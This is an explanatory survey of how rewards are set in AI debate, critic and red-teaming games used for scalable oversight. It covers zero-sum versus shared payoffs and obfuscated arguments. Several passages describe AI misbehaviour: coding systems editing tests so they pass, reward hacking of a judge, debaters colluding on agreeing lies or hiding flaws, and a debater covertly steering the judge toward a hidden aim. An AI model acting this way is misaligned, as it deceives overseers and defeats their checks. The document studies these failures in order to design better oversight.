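# Zero-sum or partly cooperative rewards in AI debate and red-teaming

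## How payoffs differ between oversight games

An oversight game is a game between AI models whose outcome an overseer uses as a verdict or a training reward. Two models may argue a question before a judge, one model may criticise another's solution, or one may try to trick another into unsafe behaviour. The main choice in rewarding the players is whether one player's gain should always be the other's loss, or whether they should also share some reward.

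Developers need these games because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works best when a program can do the grading, by comparing a number with a known solution or running tests on code. Even then, a model can score well without solving the problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) mentions coding systems that edit the test cases so that they always pass. No program can grade open-ended research or a summary of a very long document, so a person or a weaker model has to grade work that it may be unable to check. Researchers call the problem of training models well under these conditions scalable oversight.

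In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) explain why a game might help people oversee AI. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. Answers with subtle flaws are harder to judge. The person may be unable to find a flaw but able to recognise it once another model points it out. That model may be wrong, so the first model needs a chance to reply, and so on. The paper's analogy is the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program, is any good. But if a second copy of the program answers the move and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score.

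The analogy with Go is imperfect in a way that matters a great deal for payoffs, because a fallible judge decides who wins an oversight game, rather than the rules.

### The players

The judge is the human or weaker model that reads the players' messages and decides the outcome. Debaters argue for rival answers, or for and against a single answer. A critic comments on an answer written by another player, called the solver or proposer, but need not oppose it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, the critic may agree with the proposer, which makes it "closer to a verifier than an advocate". The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent.

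Provers and verifiers come from complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier that a claim is true. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) applies the idea to neural networks and sets four conditions: the verifier's objective is to output the true answer; the verifier cannot do this alone; any prover could output it; and the objectives of provers and verifiers do not fully coincide. Debate fits this scheme as a game with two provers and one verifier. In red-teaming, an attacker writes prompts meant to get bad responses from a defender.

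### Opposed, common and mixed payoffs

*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a common-payoff game as one in which, for every combination of actions, all players get the same payoff as one another. Two drivers on a road without rules play such a game, because both do well if they keep to the same side and both do badly otherwise. In a constant-sum game, two players' payoffs add up to the same number whatever they do, so one gains only what the other loses. If that number is zero, the game is zero-sum.

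Constant-sum and zero-sum games are strategically equivalent, because adding a fixed amount to a player's payoffs does not change which outcome is best for that player. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reward a solver with the fraction of judge votes in its favour and a critic with the remainder. If six of eight votes go to the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The rewards sum to 1 rather than 0, but the equilibria are the same.

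Many games lie between the extremes. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example, a couple would rather see a film together than apart but disagree about which film. Payoffs like these are partly cooperative, meaning that the players' interests conflict in part but some outcomes are better for both players than others.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Designers of oversight games care about equilibria because training, if it settles, may settle near one. But an equilibrium need not be good for any player. Shoham and Leyton-Brown present the prisoner's dilemma as two users each choosing between correct and defective internet software. If both choose the defective version, each suffers a delay of 3 milliseconds, compared with 1 millisecond if both choose the correct version. But each user does better with the defective version whatever the other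 chooses, so neither switches to the correct one.

In a zero-sum game, two players can never both gain from a joint plan, because any outcome that is better for one is worse for the other. This is the main reason to use opposed rewards if the overseer worries about collusion, meaning coordination between players that defeats the overseer's purpose. If the players share part of the reward, there can be plans that benefit both.

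A single formula covers the range:

reward = (1 − c) × own win + c × shared score

Here own win is the player's share of the verdict, so the two players' wins add up to 1. Both players receive the same shared score, a number between 0 and 1, and c is the weight on that score, also between 0 and 1. The two rewards add up to (1 − c) + 2c × shared score. At c = 0 the total is always 1, so the game is constant-sum. For any higher c the total rises with the shared score, and at c = 1 both players receive the same reward.

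An early experiment shows how much the weight alone can change what players learn. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two agents to play the video game Pong against each other. A player always lost one point for missing the ball, while the reward for getting it past the opponent varied from +1 to −1. These rewards fit the formula above if a win is worth +1, a loss is worth −1 and the shared score is −1 for every lost ball, because the scorer then receives 1 − 2c and the loser −1.

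The trained agents hit the ball about 7 times per point at c = 0, 4.3 times at c = 0.5, and about 6 times at c = 0.75. At c = 1 the average was 655, but results varied enormously because the agents only sometimes found a way to pass the ball back and forth almost indefinitely. Play therefore did not become more cooperative in step with the payoff. From c = 0.5 upward, the agents also stopped deliberately serving the ball, because starting a rally risked a shared penalty and could no longer earn them anything.

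OpenAI used a similar mixture inside a team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a "team spirit" weight that blends each of five heroes' own rewards with the team's average. Full sharing was the goal, but a lower weight helped early in training because it gave each agent a clearer signal about its own actions. With two debaters, the shared score has to measure something other than who won. Their wins always add up to 1, so the average is always 0.5. Mixing in that average leaves the game constant-sum at every weight, and at c = 1 each debater would get 0.5 regardless of what either said.

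### What the shared score is made from

Suppose a solver has given a wrong answer and the critic can either expose the flaw or endorse the answer. In this example, with invented numbers, the critic gets 0.75 of the judge's votes if it exposes the flaw. If it endorses the answer, it gets 0.10 and the solver gets 0.90.

The shared score could be based on ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the judge. Both players would then receive the fraction of votes that were correct, which is 0.75 after exposure and 0.10 after endorsement. The score could instead be the judge's satisfaction with the exchange, for example 0.40 after an argument that leaves the judge uneasy and 0.90 after a harmonious one. Each cell gives the solver's reward first and the critic's second.

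| Weight | Truth: expose | Truth: endorse | Satisfaction: expose | Satisfaction: endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.325, 0.575 | 0.90, 0.50 |
| c = 1 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.90 |

When the shared score is based on ground truth, the critic earns its highest reward by exposing the flaw, whatever the weight c. The solver's incentive depends on c. It gains from hiding its error at c = 0, is indifferent at c = 0.5, and gains from exposure at c = 1. Likewise, a critic facing a correct answer gains by persuading the judge that the answer is wrong when c is below 0.5, and loses by doing so when c is above 0.5. Sharing a truthful score therefore removes the incentive to mislead when c is above 0.5.

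This approach requires labels, so someone has to know the right answer to each training question, but the overseer turned to a game because those answers were missing. Kenton and colleagues withhold labels from the debaters' training for this reason, since anyone who had labels could simply use them as the reward. That argument may overlook another use of labels. Hammond and Adam-Day train their verifier on labelled examples in the hope that what it learns will carry over to cases without labels. A cooperative critic could use labels in the same way, but the whole method would then depend on that generalisation.

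Rewarding both players for the judge's satisfaction requires no labels, but it quickly weakens the critic's incentive to expose the flaw as c rises. The critic's gain from exposing it falls from 0.65 at c = 0 to 0.075 at c = 0.5, and disappears just below c = 0.57. At c = 1, both players earn 0.90 if the critic endorses the error and 0.40 if it does not. If the solver has no answer that would please the judge more, it is a Nash equilibrium for the solver to give the pleasing wrong answer and the critic to endorse it.

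This is judge hacking, which means winning reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. It can happen at c = 0 too, but then the other player loses reward and has a reason to object. When both players' rewards depend only on the judge's approval, neither has a reason to object, and their incentives are much the same as those of a single model trained to win the judge's approval. Kenton and colleagues trained such a model as their baseline, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

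Vojta Kovařík's 2020 post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* shows how the problem can arise without flattery. A debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If confusion leads to a draw, the debater does better by pointing out the flaw. If the overseer penalises both debaters for an inconclusive debate, staying silent earns a higher expected reward, even though the penalty sounds like a sensible way to encourage clarity.

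A shared score can seem less subjective than "satisfaction" and still come from a judge. In *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a conversation model earns reward when its response is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and a feedback model earns reward when its advice improves the conversation model's score. Both rewards depend on labels from a language model, so its mistakes affect both players' rewards.

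Not all payoffs fit on the line from c = 0 to c = 1, since two players' rewards may measure different things. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker its own goal, because an attacker with rewards exactly opposed to the defender's could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

### Rewards and instructions

The discussion so far treats the payoff as a training reward. After each game, an algorithm computes the players' rewards and adjusts the models' weights. Training often uses self-play, in which one model, or several models trained together, play the opposing roles. Over many games, behaviour shifts toward whatever earns more reward, whether or not the prompt includes the payoff.

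In other experiments, the model is not in training, and the prompt only describes a payoff ("you both win if the judge is right"). The model receives no reward and its weights do not change, so the description is just an instruction. Its effect depends on how earlier training taught the model to respond to such text.

Language models' responses to stated payoffs need not follow game theory. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) puts language models in a prisoner's dilemma where each player receives 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 0 and its partner 10. Multiplying every number by the same positive factor doesn't change the best replies or the equilibria, so game theory predicts no effect on rational players, but the models' level of cooperation changed. Telling debaters to cooperate is therefore weak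 evidence about what a shared reward would train them to do. Prompts and training rewards can also conflict. When Kenton and colleagues prompted their model to be misaligned, training on the judge's verdicts still raised its accuracy.

To understand what an oversight game encourages, one needs to know four things: what earns each player reward, whether the rewards always add up to the same number, whether assigning them requires ground-truth labels, and whether the payoff is a training reward or only an instruction. Whether the total is constant can be less clear than a paper's own description suggests. The solver and critic in Kenton and colleagues' game divide a fixed number of votes, but a critic that exceeds its word limit is also penalized, and the penalty is not added to the solver's reward, so the total varies.

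## The 2018 debate proposal and the case for strictly opposed rewards

The debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 is zero-sum. The training reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so computing it requires no ground-truth labels.

### The game and its central claim

A game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
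3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for example whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. Training pushes each debater to maximise its own chance of winning.

Once training is over, users can stop after step 2 and take the opening answer.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bob only had to beat Alaska. Friends planning a trip would let her switch, but the rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument. If both debaters always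 choose their strongest reply, that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

A counting problem shows how much debate might extend what a weak judge can decide. Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes only about n splits.

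Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With a judge limited to polynomial time, optimal play over polynomially many steps can solve any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks one model's answer can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. It also depends on Bob having a reason to pick the bad half, which the opposed rewards give him.

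For real judges and models, the proposal rests on the paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is an empirical claim, and it may be true for some kinds of question but not others. If it is true, Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play can find something close to such an equilibrium. The claim can fail when arguments are obfuscated, meaning that neither player can locate their flaws with feasible effort. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a newer protocol that avoids such arguments for some problems.

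The paper's only experiment was small. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time when the players chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

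The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. When it could change that digit during play, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The honest player still had an advantage, but neither player could lie about a pixel, which rules out most of what makes lying effective in ordinary argument. A search program with full access to the judge chose the moves, so the experiment trained no debaters and could not show how a different payoff would have changed their behavior.

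Irving and colleagues considered making the rewards less strictly opposed by rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, since training a powerful AI to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They rejected this because nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base the reward. The overseer would end up rewarding statements that seem honest, and two debaters could both get the full reward by telling lies that agree with each other.

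"AI Safety via Debate" is more favorable to changes that keep the rewards opposed. With a simple win-or-lose verdict, a debater who is behind has reason to gamble, perhaps by saying something misleading that has a small chance of working. The judge could instead give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score, so that a gamble that lowers the expected score is no longer worth taking. This is harder for the judge, who must decide how much better one debater did as well as which one won.

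Opposed rewards may also make training unstable. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then lose the ability to catch lies because there are none left to practice on. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier versions of the debaters sometimes prevents such cycles.

### How a shared penalty can reward silence

Debaters who are both rewarded might lie together, but a debater could also leave a flaw unmentioned without any joint plan. In Kovařík's example, the flaw is hard to explain, so criticizing it adds 5% to the debater's chance of winning but carries a 10% risk of confusing the judge.

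Kovařík gives no baseline, so working the example through takes some extra assumptions. Suppose that a debater who stays silent wins with probability 0.50, and that one who criticises wins 0.55 of the debates in which the judge reaches a clear verdict. A win pays 1, a loss pays 0, and a confused judge means that each side receives d. The value of criticising is then:

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × d = 0.495 + 0.1d

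| Choice | Payment for confusion (d) | Critic's expected reward | Opponent's expected reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | any | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Criticise | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1.000 |
| Criticise | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.410 | 0.910 |
| Criticise | 0 | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.900 |

If confusion counts as a draw and gives each side 0.5, criticism has an expected reward of 0.545, compared with 0.50 for silence, so the debater should speak. If confusion gives both sides 0, the expected reward for criticism falls to 0.495 and silence is better. If confusion gives each side d, the expected reward for criticism is 0.495 + 0.1d. This equals 0.50 when d = 0.05, so the debater stays silent whenever d is lower than that.

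The 5% and 10% figures come from Kovařík, as does the contrast between a draw and a loss for both. The 0.50 baseline, the value of 0.5 for a draw, and the choice to apply the 5% only to clear verdicts are additions. The last of these affects the result, because criticism would increase the critic's expected reward even at d = 0 if it raised the overall chance of winning to 0.55 and confusion only replaced debates that the critic would have lost.

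The result in this example is also sensitive to how often criticism confuses the judge. If the rate were 9% instead of 10%, criticism would be worth 0.5005 even with no reward for confusion, slightly more than silence, and the debater would speak. At 20%, the debater would speak only if the reward for confusion were more than 0.30. A shared penalty for confusion therefore deters criticism when a flaw is hard to explain and exposing it brings only a small advantage. If confusion instead leads to a draw worth 0.5, which keeps the game constant-sum, criticism beats silence at any rate of confusion below 100%.

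Under the harshest rule, criticizing lowers the critic's score by only 0.005 and the opponent's by 0.095. A debater rewarded with its own score minus the opponent's would therefore still criticize, because doing so gives it a lead of 0.09 for any value of d. But subtracting the opponent's score makes the game zero-sum again.

Kovařík generalises from this, arguing that any departure from fully opposed rewards will probably force debaters to choose between exposing flaws and protecting the total reward they divide. He suggests testing a proposed rule by imagining greedy and extremely clever people playing under it. He is right to say only "probably", since a shared reward based on ground truth does not discourage a debater from criticising a wrong answer. His argument is strongest against shared rewards that depend on how the debate went, which are the kind an overseer can give without ground-truth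 labels.

He also limits the argument to debates that help a person check whether an AI's answer is safe. Debates with other purposes might benefit from penalising both sides when the listener ends up confused, and Kovařík thinks these are worth pursuing as long as designers say which kind they mean.

### A proposal for rewards that do not sum to zero

Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes debate similarly but takes the opposite view of payoffs. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show a person why it is bad. One player makes a proposal, and the players reply to each other until they have nothing to add or the debate stops at random. After each turn, the judge scores the new statement on its own merits. A player who seems to defeat the previous argument gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. Conceding, or saying something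 unconvincing, scores 0. The points accumulate over the debate, so the reward does not depend on a final verdict.

The larger penalty is meant to make a beaten player concede. Suppose such a player instead gives a convincing but false reply, which the opponent will refute unless the debate stops first. If the debate stops with probability p, the false reply earns 1 point now and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)L. If L is 1, as in a zero-sum version, the value is p, and lying always beats conceding. If L is 2, the value is 2p − 1, which is negative when the debate is more likely to continue than to stop. At p = 0.1, the false reply is worth +0.1 under the zero-sum rule and −0.8 under Demski's.

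But the same penalty can also deter an honest critic. Exposing a lie earns the critic 1 point, but the critic loses 2 if the liar responds with another convincing falsehood. Ignoring later turns, criticism raises the critic's expected score only if the liar succeeds less than half the time. In the comments, Rohin Shah pointed out that the opening player could therefore lie and the other player might concede to avoid losing points. This resembles the problem in Kovařík's example. Each successful attack lowers the players' combined score by 1, so both can benefit if neither attacks. Demski had already compared the game, away from its honest equilibrium, to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

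Shah also made a more basic objection. If every argument, honest or not, has some convincing reply, then nothing in the game separates honest statements from dishonest ones, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. If honest arguments instead run out of convincing replies before the debate ends, the honest player gets the last word and zero-sum scoring works too. Demski later agreed with most of this and added a note to the post conceding that it gives little reason to prefer the non-zero-sum rule. Demski thought the rule might still help if lies are merely harder to find during training, but only in odd circumstances.

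Two of Demski's other points do not depend on whether the scoring rule works. One is that developers might want to penalise a model's intention to lie, if they had tools that could detect it. In a zero-sum debate, a player with no honest way to win has a reason to lie, so the penalty would conflict with the game's reward. Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same answer, so the rules never force anyone to lie. Still, a debater who faces a better answer and has no true objection to it loses little by making a false one.

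When a commenter raised the common fear that shared rewards lead to collusion, Demski replied that this treats training too much like a negotiation between people. If training rewards each move only for its immediate result, Demski argued, players in a prisoner's dilemma will learn to defect. That is a fair answer to worries about elaborate bargains between debaters, but it doesn't address Kovařík's example, where a debater does better by staying silent within a single debate and needs nothing from its opponent.

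### When the truth wins under opposed rewards

Opposed rewards give a debater a reason to speak, but the truth may still lose. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple model to find out when it wins. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function of those features. Two debaters who know the whole list each propose an answer. They then take turns until each has revealed N features, and they cannot misreport one. The judge updates correctly on every feature but ignores the fact that the debaters chose which ones to show. One debater's reward is:

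|judge's estimate − opponent's answer| − |judge's estimate − own answer|

The other debater receives the negative of this, so the game is zero-sum.

If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on no more than N, the correct answer wins, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. Debate can fail if the answer depends on even one more. Suppose the correct answer is 1 if N + 1 particular features all equal exactly 1, and 0 otherwise, and that they all do equal 1. The judge considers this so unlikely that the estimate stays at 0 until the last of these features is revealed. An honest debater can reveal only N of them, and the opponent can spend every turn on irrelevant features. Both debaters therefore do best by answering 0 from the start, even though that answer has the largest possible error. If the question is instead whether an odd or even number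 of N + 1 features equal 1, the judge stays at 50–50 until every feature is revealed, and the average error is one half.

These failures occur with flawless debaters in a strictly zero-sum game, so they are a drawback of opposed rewards. The two debaters have 2N turns between them, enough to reveal all N + 1 features, but one of them gains by wasting its turns. If both were rewarded for the accuracy of the judge's estimate, they would divide the work and could settle questions that depend on up to 2N features. Training them that way would require ground-truth labels.

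Kovařík and Carey also describe stalling. A debater can keep revealing features that seem to destroy the opponent's case, each of which takes the opponent one or more turns to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

Debate does better when the features are independent pieces of evidence on a yes-or-no question, so that their effects on the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) add up. Each debater shows its strongest evidence first, only one answer is optimal, and the judge's error in log-odds is the difference between the evidence that the two sides had no time to present. The error is small if this remaining evidence is weak or evenly balanced. A test based on this model requires no labels. If reversing the order in which the debaters speak changes their rewards a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

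The model defines debate as zero-sum, so none of these theorems compares opposed rewards with shared ones. Kovařík and Carey warn, without proving it, that if both debaters gain when both answers look good, each has a reason not to point out problems with the other's answer.

### Debaters with interests outside the game

Even if an overseer makes the rewards strictly opposed, the debaters may care about something other than those rewards. Two theory papers from autumn 2026 analyze what can happen in that case.

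Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, considers n models that know the correct answer and want a person to choose theirs. They also care slightly about whether the person ends up right. Each model's utility is:

U = I + ε × H

Here I is 1 if the person selects that model, H is 1 if the person's final answer is correct, and each is 0 otherwise. The person selects exactly one model, so the I terms sum to 1 and the models' rewards total 1 + nεH. The competition to be chosen is constant-sum, while ε adds a small shared incentive, toward a correct answer if ε is positive and an incorrect one if it is negative. The models already have this incentive, so the overseer does not need labels to provide it.

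The models answer one after another, each seeing the earlier answers. If they agree, the person must accept their answer. If they disagree, they enter a debate in which each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of a false answer and 1 + λ to the score of the true one. A positive λ means the truth is easier to support, which is similar to the central claim of the 2018 proposal.

Sornwanee proves that when λ is positive and ε is negative, the models all tell the truth if their number is even and all lie if it is odd. The results are reversed when λ is negative and ε is positive. The cases of two and three models show why. When two models disagree, each side presents the same amount of evidence, so λ decides the debate. If truth has the edge, either model can beat a lie by contradicting it, so both do better by telling the truth. With three models, the majority wins regardless of λ. Each model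 does best by joining the side it expects the others to join, and the tiny common interest, ε, determines which side that is.

The proofs assume two possible answers, very small values of λ and ε, and a debate long enough for the evidence to outweigh the person's initial opinion. They also assume that each model correctly anticipates how the later ones will respond, and that the person, like the judge in Kovařík and Carey's model, ignores how the models selected their evidence. The contrast between odd and even numbers depends on exact ties between equally persuasive models, and may not hold in practice. The two-model result is more informative. Competition leads both models to tell the truth if the truth is easier to support and to lie if lies are easier to support, even if they would slightly prefer the person to reach the other answer.

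Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater whose outside interest doesn't conflict with winning. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe and picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which is not part of the question. The verdict is correct, but the debater has also influenced the judge's view of the maintenance.

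The formal version uses an existing protocol for checking a long random computation. Alice claims that the computation outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3. At each of T steps, she reports the probability that the next bit is 1. Bob can challenge a report. The judge then takes samples to check whether the report was accurate enough, and Alice wins if it was. Otherwise, Bob wins. Alice also knows a hidden bit Q, equal to +1 or −1, and shifts every report by Δ × Q.

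Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's true probability of "yes". Here d is 150K rounded up, and K measures how much small changes in the human judgements behind the computation can change its output. The information the record reveals about Q grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until little uncertainty about Q remains. Bob has no reason to object, because he can win a challenge only by showing that a single report is too inaccurate.

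The leak is slow, though. With K = 1, each shift must stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. The theorems also require an honest Bob who takes enough samples. For the result on leaked information, no step can be nearly certain, and the judge must be unsure about Q beforehand. The paper also assumes that Alice has a hidden aim and leaves open whether training would produce one.

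Their remedy keeps the rewards opposed and gives Bob more ways to win by letting him also challenge a persistent drift in Alice's reports over the last W steps. An unbiased Alice defending a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, while one who shifts her reports by 1/(d√W) or more wins with probability at most 1/150. With a larger W, Bob can catch smaller shifts, but the judge has more to check.

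## Obfuscated arguments and the zero-sum protocols built to prevent them

Opposed rewards give a debater a reason to expose a flaw in the opponent's argument, but the debater still has to find it. Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that, in practice, honest debaters often lose because they can't find the flaw.

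### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano ran debates in which people took the place of the AI models. The questions were physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a short test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so they would need the debaters' help.

Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and better rules stopped most of these tactics. When debaters dodged questions, Barnes and Christiano required each round to end by choosing one claim and an objection to it, which the next round had to settle. When a debater used a vague phrase and later picked whichever meaning suited them, the opponent could question that debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

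One of these changes was to the payoff. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored the debaters by how much more probability one gave the actual outcome than the other did. The game is still zero-sum, but on a logarithmic scale the exaggeration gains 0.02 when the statement is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

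None of the new rules stopped obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime can choose some size X and claim that the number has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could reliably say which one to attack could also factor the number by repeatedly halving the range, and nobody knows a feasible way to factor it.

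Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. Their general method is harder to spot. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a related statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then argues for A and for "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. The debater can split each part again the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, only one of them false, and nobody knows which. Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this for every physics question they studied.

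The judge cannot side with a debater just for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. If the judge checks one step, the correct argument always passes and the obfuscated one almost always does too. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step before the honest side could win.

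Larger rewards do not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because they give an honest debater more reason to search for the false claim but no information about where it is. A debater who guesses at each of ten two-way splits will find the claim in about one debate in a thousand. The liar wins nearly all of the others, so zero-sum training would tend to reinforce obfuscation. Rewarding both debaters for a correct verdict would remove the liar's motive, but this requires ground-truth labels to determine which verdicts are correct.

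*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same failure in terms of computation. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and a person can check each step only after a debater expands it into 1,000 smaller ones. If the opponent knows which step is wrong, the debaters need to expand only that step, so the debate covers 2,000 steps instead of a million. If neither debater knows the answers to the 1,000 steps, the opponent may have to go through all the expansions, which eliminates the saving. The post discusses letting the opponent set a related problem with a planted solution, to test whether the first debater can solve problems of that kind. This test works for some problems but not others.

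An earlier protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoids the difficulty by making the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, so the judge needs to examine only one step. But a model may have learned shortcuts that make its own reasoning far shorter than any version a person could follow, and that version may be too long to write out.

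### Prover-estimator debate

The same three researchers proposed a different solution in 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the version revised in July 2026. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true, without having to find a flaw in it. Alice must then find a mistake in his estimates.

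1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. A trusted random draw, using Bob's probabilities, marks each subclaim true or false. A fixed rule works out whether the larger claim would then hold, and Alice is paid according to the formula below.
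5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. In the last round, a human judgement of the remaining claim replaces the random draw.

Alice's reward for each round is:

weight × direction × (outcome − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The outcome is 1 if the claim holds and 0 otherwise. Alice also earns a small opening reward if her answer matches one drawn from Bob's first estimate. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's total reward, so the game is zero-sum. Calculating the rewards does not require knowing the answer to the original question.

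Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime and splits the possible range of its smallest factor into ten intervals. Neither player knows which interval contains the factor, and each is equally likely. Bob gives each interval a 0.9 probability of containing no factor. Because his estimates can depend on one another, he can add that if the first nine contain no factor, the tenth certainly contains one. Alice picks an interval and says that 0.9 is too low. If a person could check the interval directly, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero, so Alice can no longer gain from a flaw that neither player can locate.

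Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. One is soundness, which means that Alice gains little from giving false answers. Whatever strategy she uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to what her correct answers alone would earn, and he needs only moderately more computing power than she does. The proof starts with crude estimates and corrects them whenever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, since it uses the true answers, but it shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists. The computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so each claim can be split into only a few subclaims.

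Completeness means that an honest Alice can earn a guaranteed reward against any Bob. It requires her to know the answers to her own subclaims and to have a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if changing each subclaim's probability by at most ε from its true value changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

Each round carries ρ times the weight of the previous one, which lets an honest Alice eventually catch a dishonest Bob. Suppose ρ is 4, the claim is split twice, and Bob's opening estimate is wrong by 0.8. To stay consistent with that estimate, Bob must misjudge some subclaim by at least 0.2, and then some part of that subclaim by at least 0.05. Alice follows the largest error down to the last round, where Bob loses 0.05 under the human judgement. His false opening estimate reduced his loss by only 0.8/64, or 0.0125. If he instead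 gives honest estimates from the first split onward, he loses the same 0.05 for contradicting his opening estimate.

The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. That definition limited errors in Bob's conditional probability for each subclaim, given the ones before it. The corrected definition limits errors in each subclaim's overall probability.

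Suppose, for example, that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that the claim holds if a majority do. Overturning it takes 17 errors among the 66. If Bob doubts each paper independently with probability 10%, he will almost never doubt 17 at once. But if he instead doubts a random group of 17 with probability 39% and otherwise doubts none, each paper still has only a 10% chance of being doubted, yet the claim fails 39% of the time. The original definition did not cover errors that occur together in this way.

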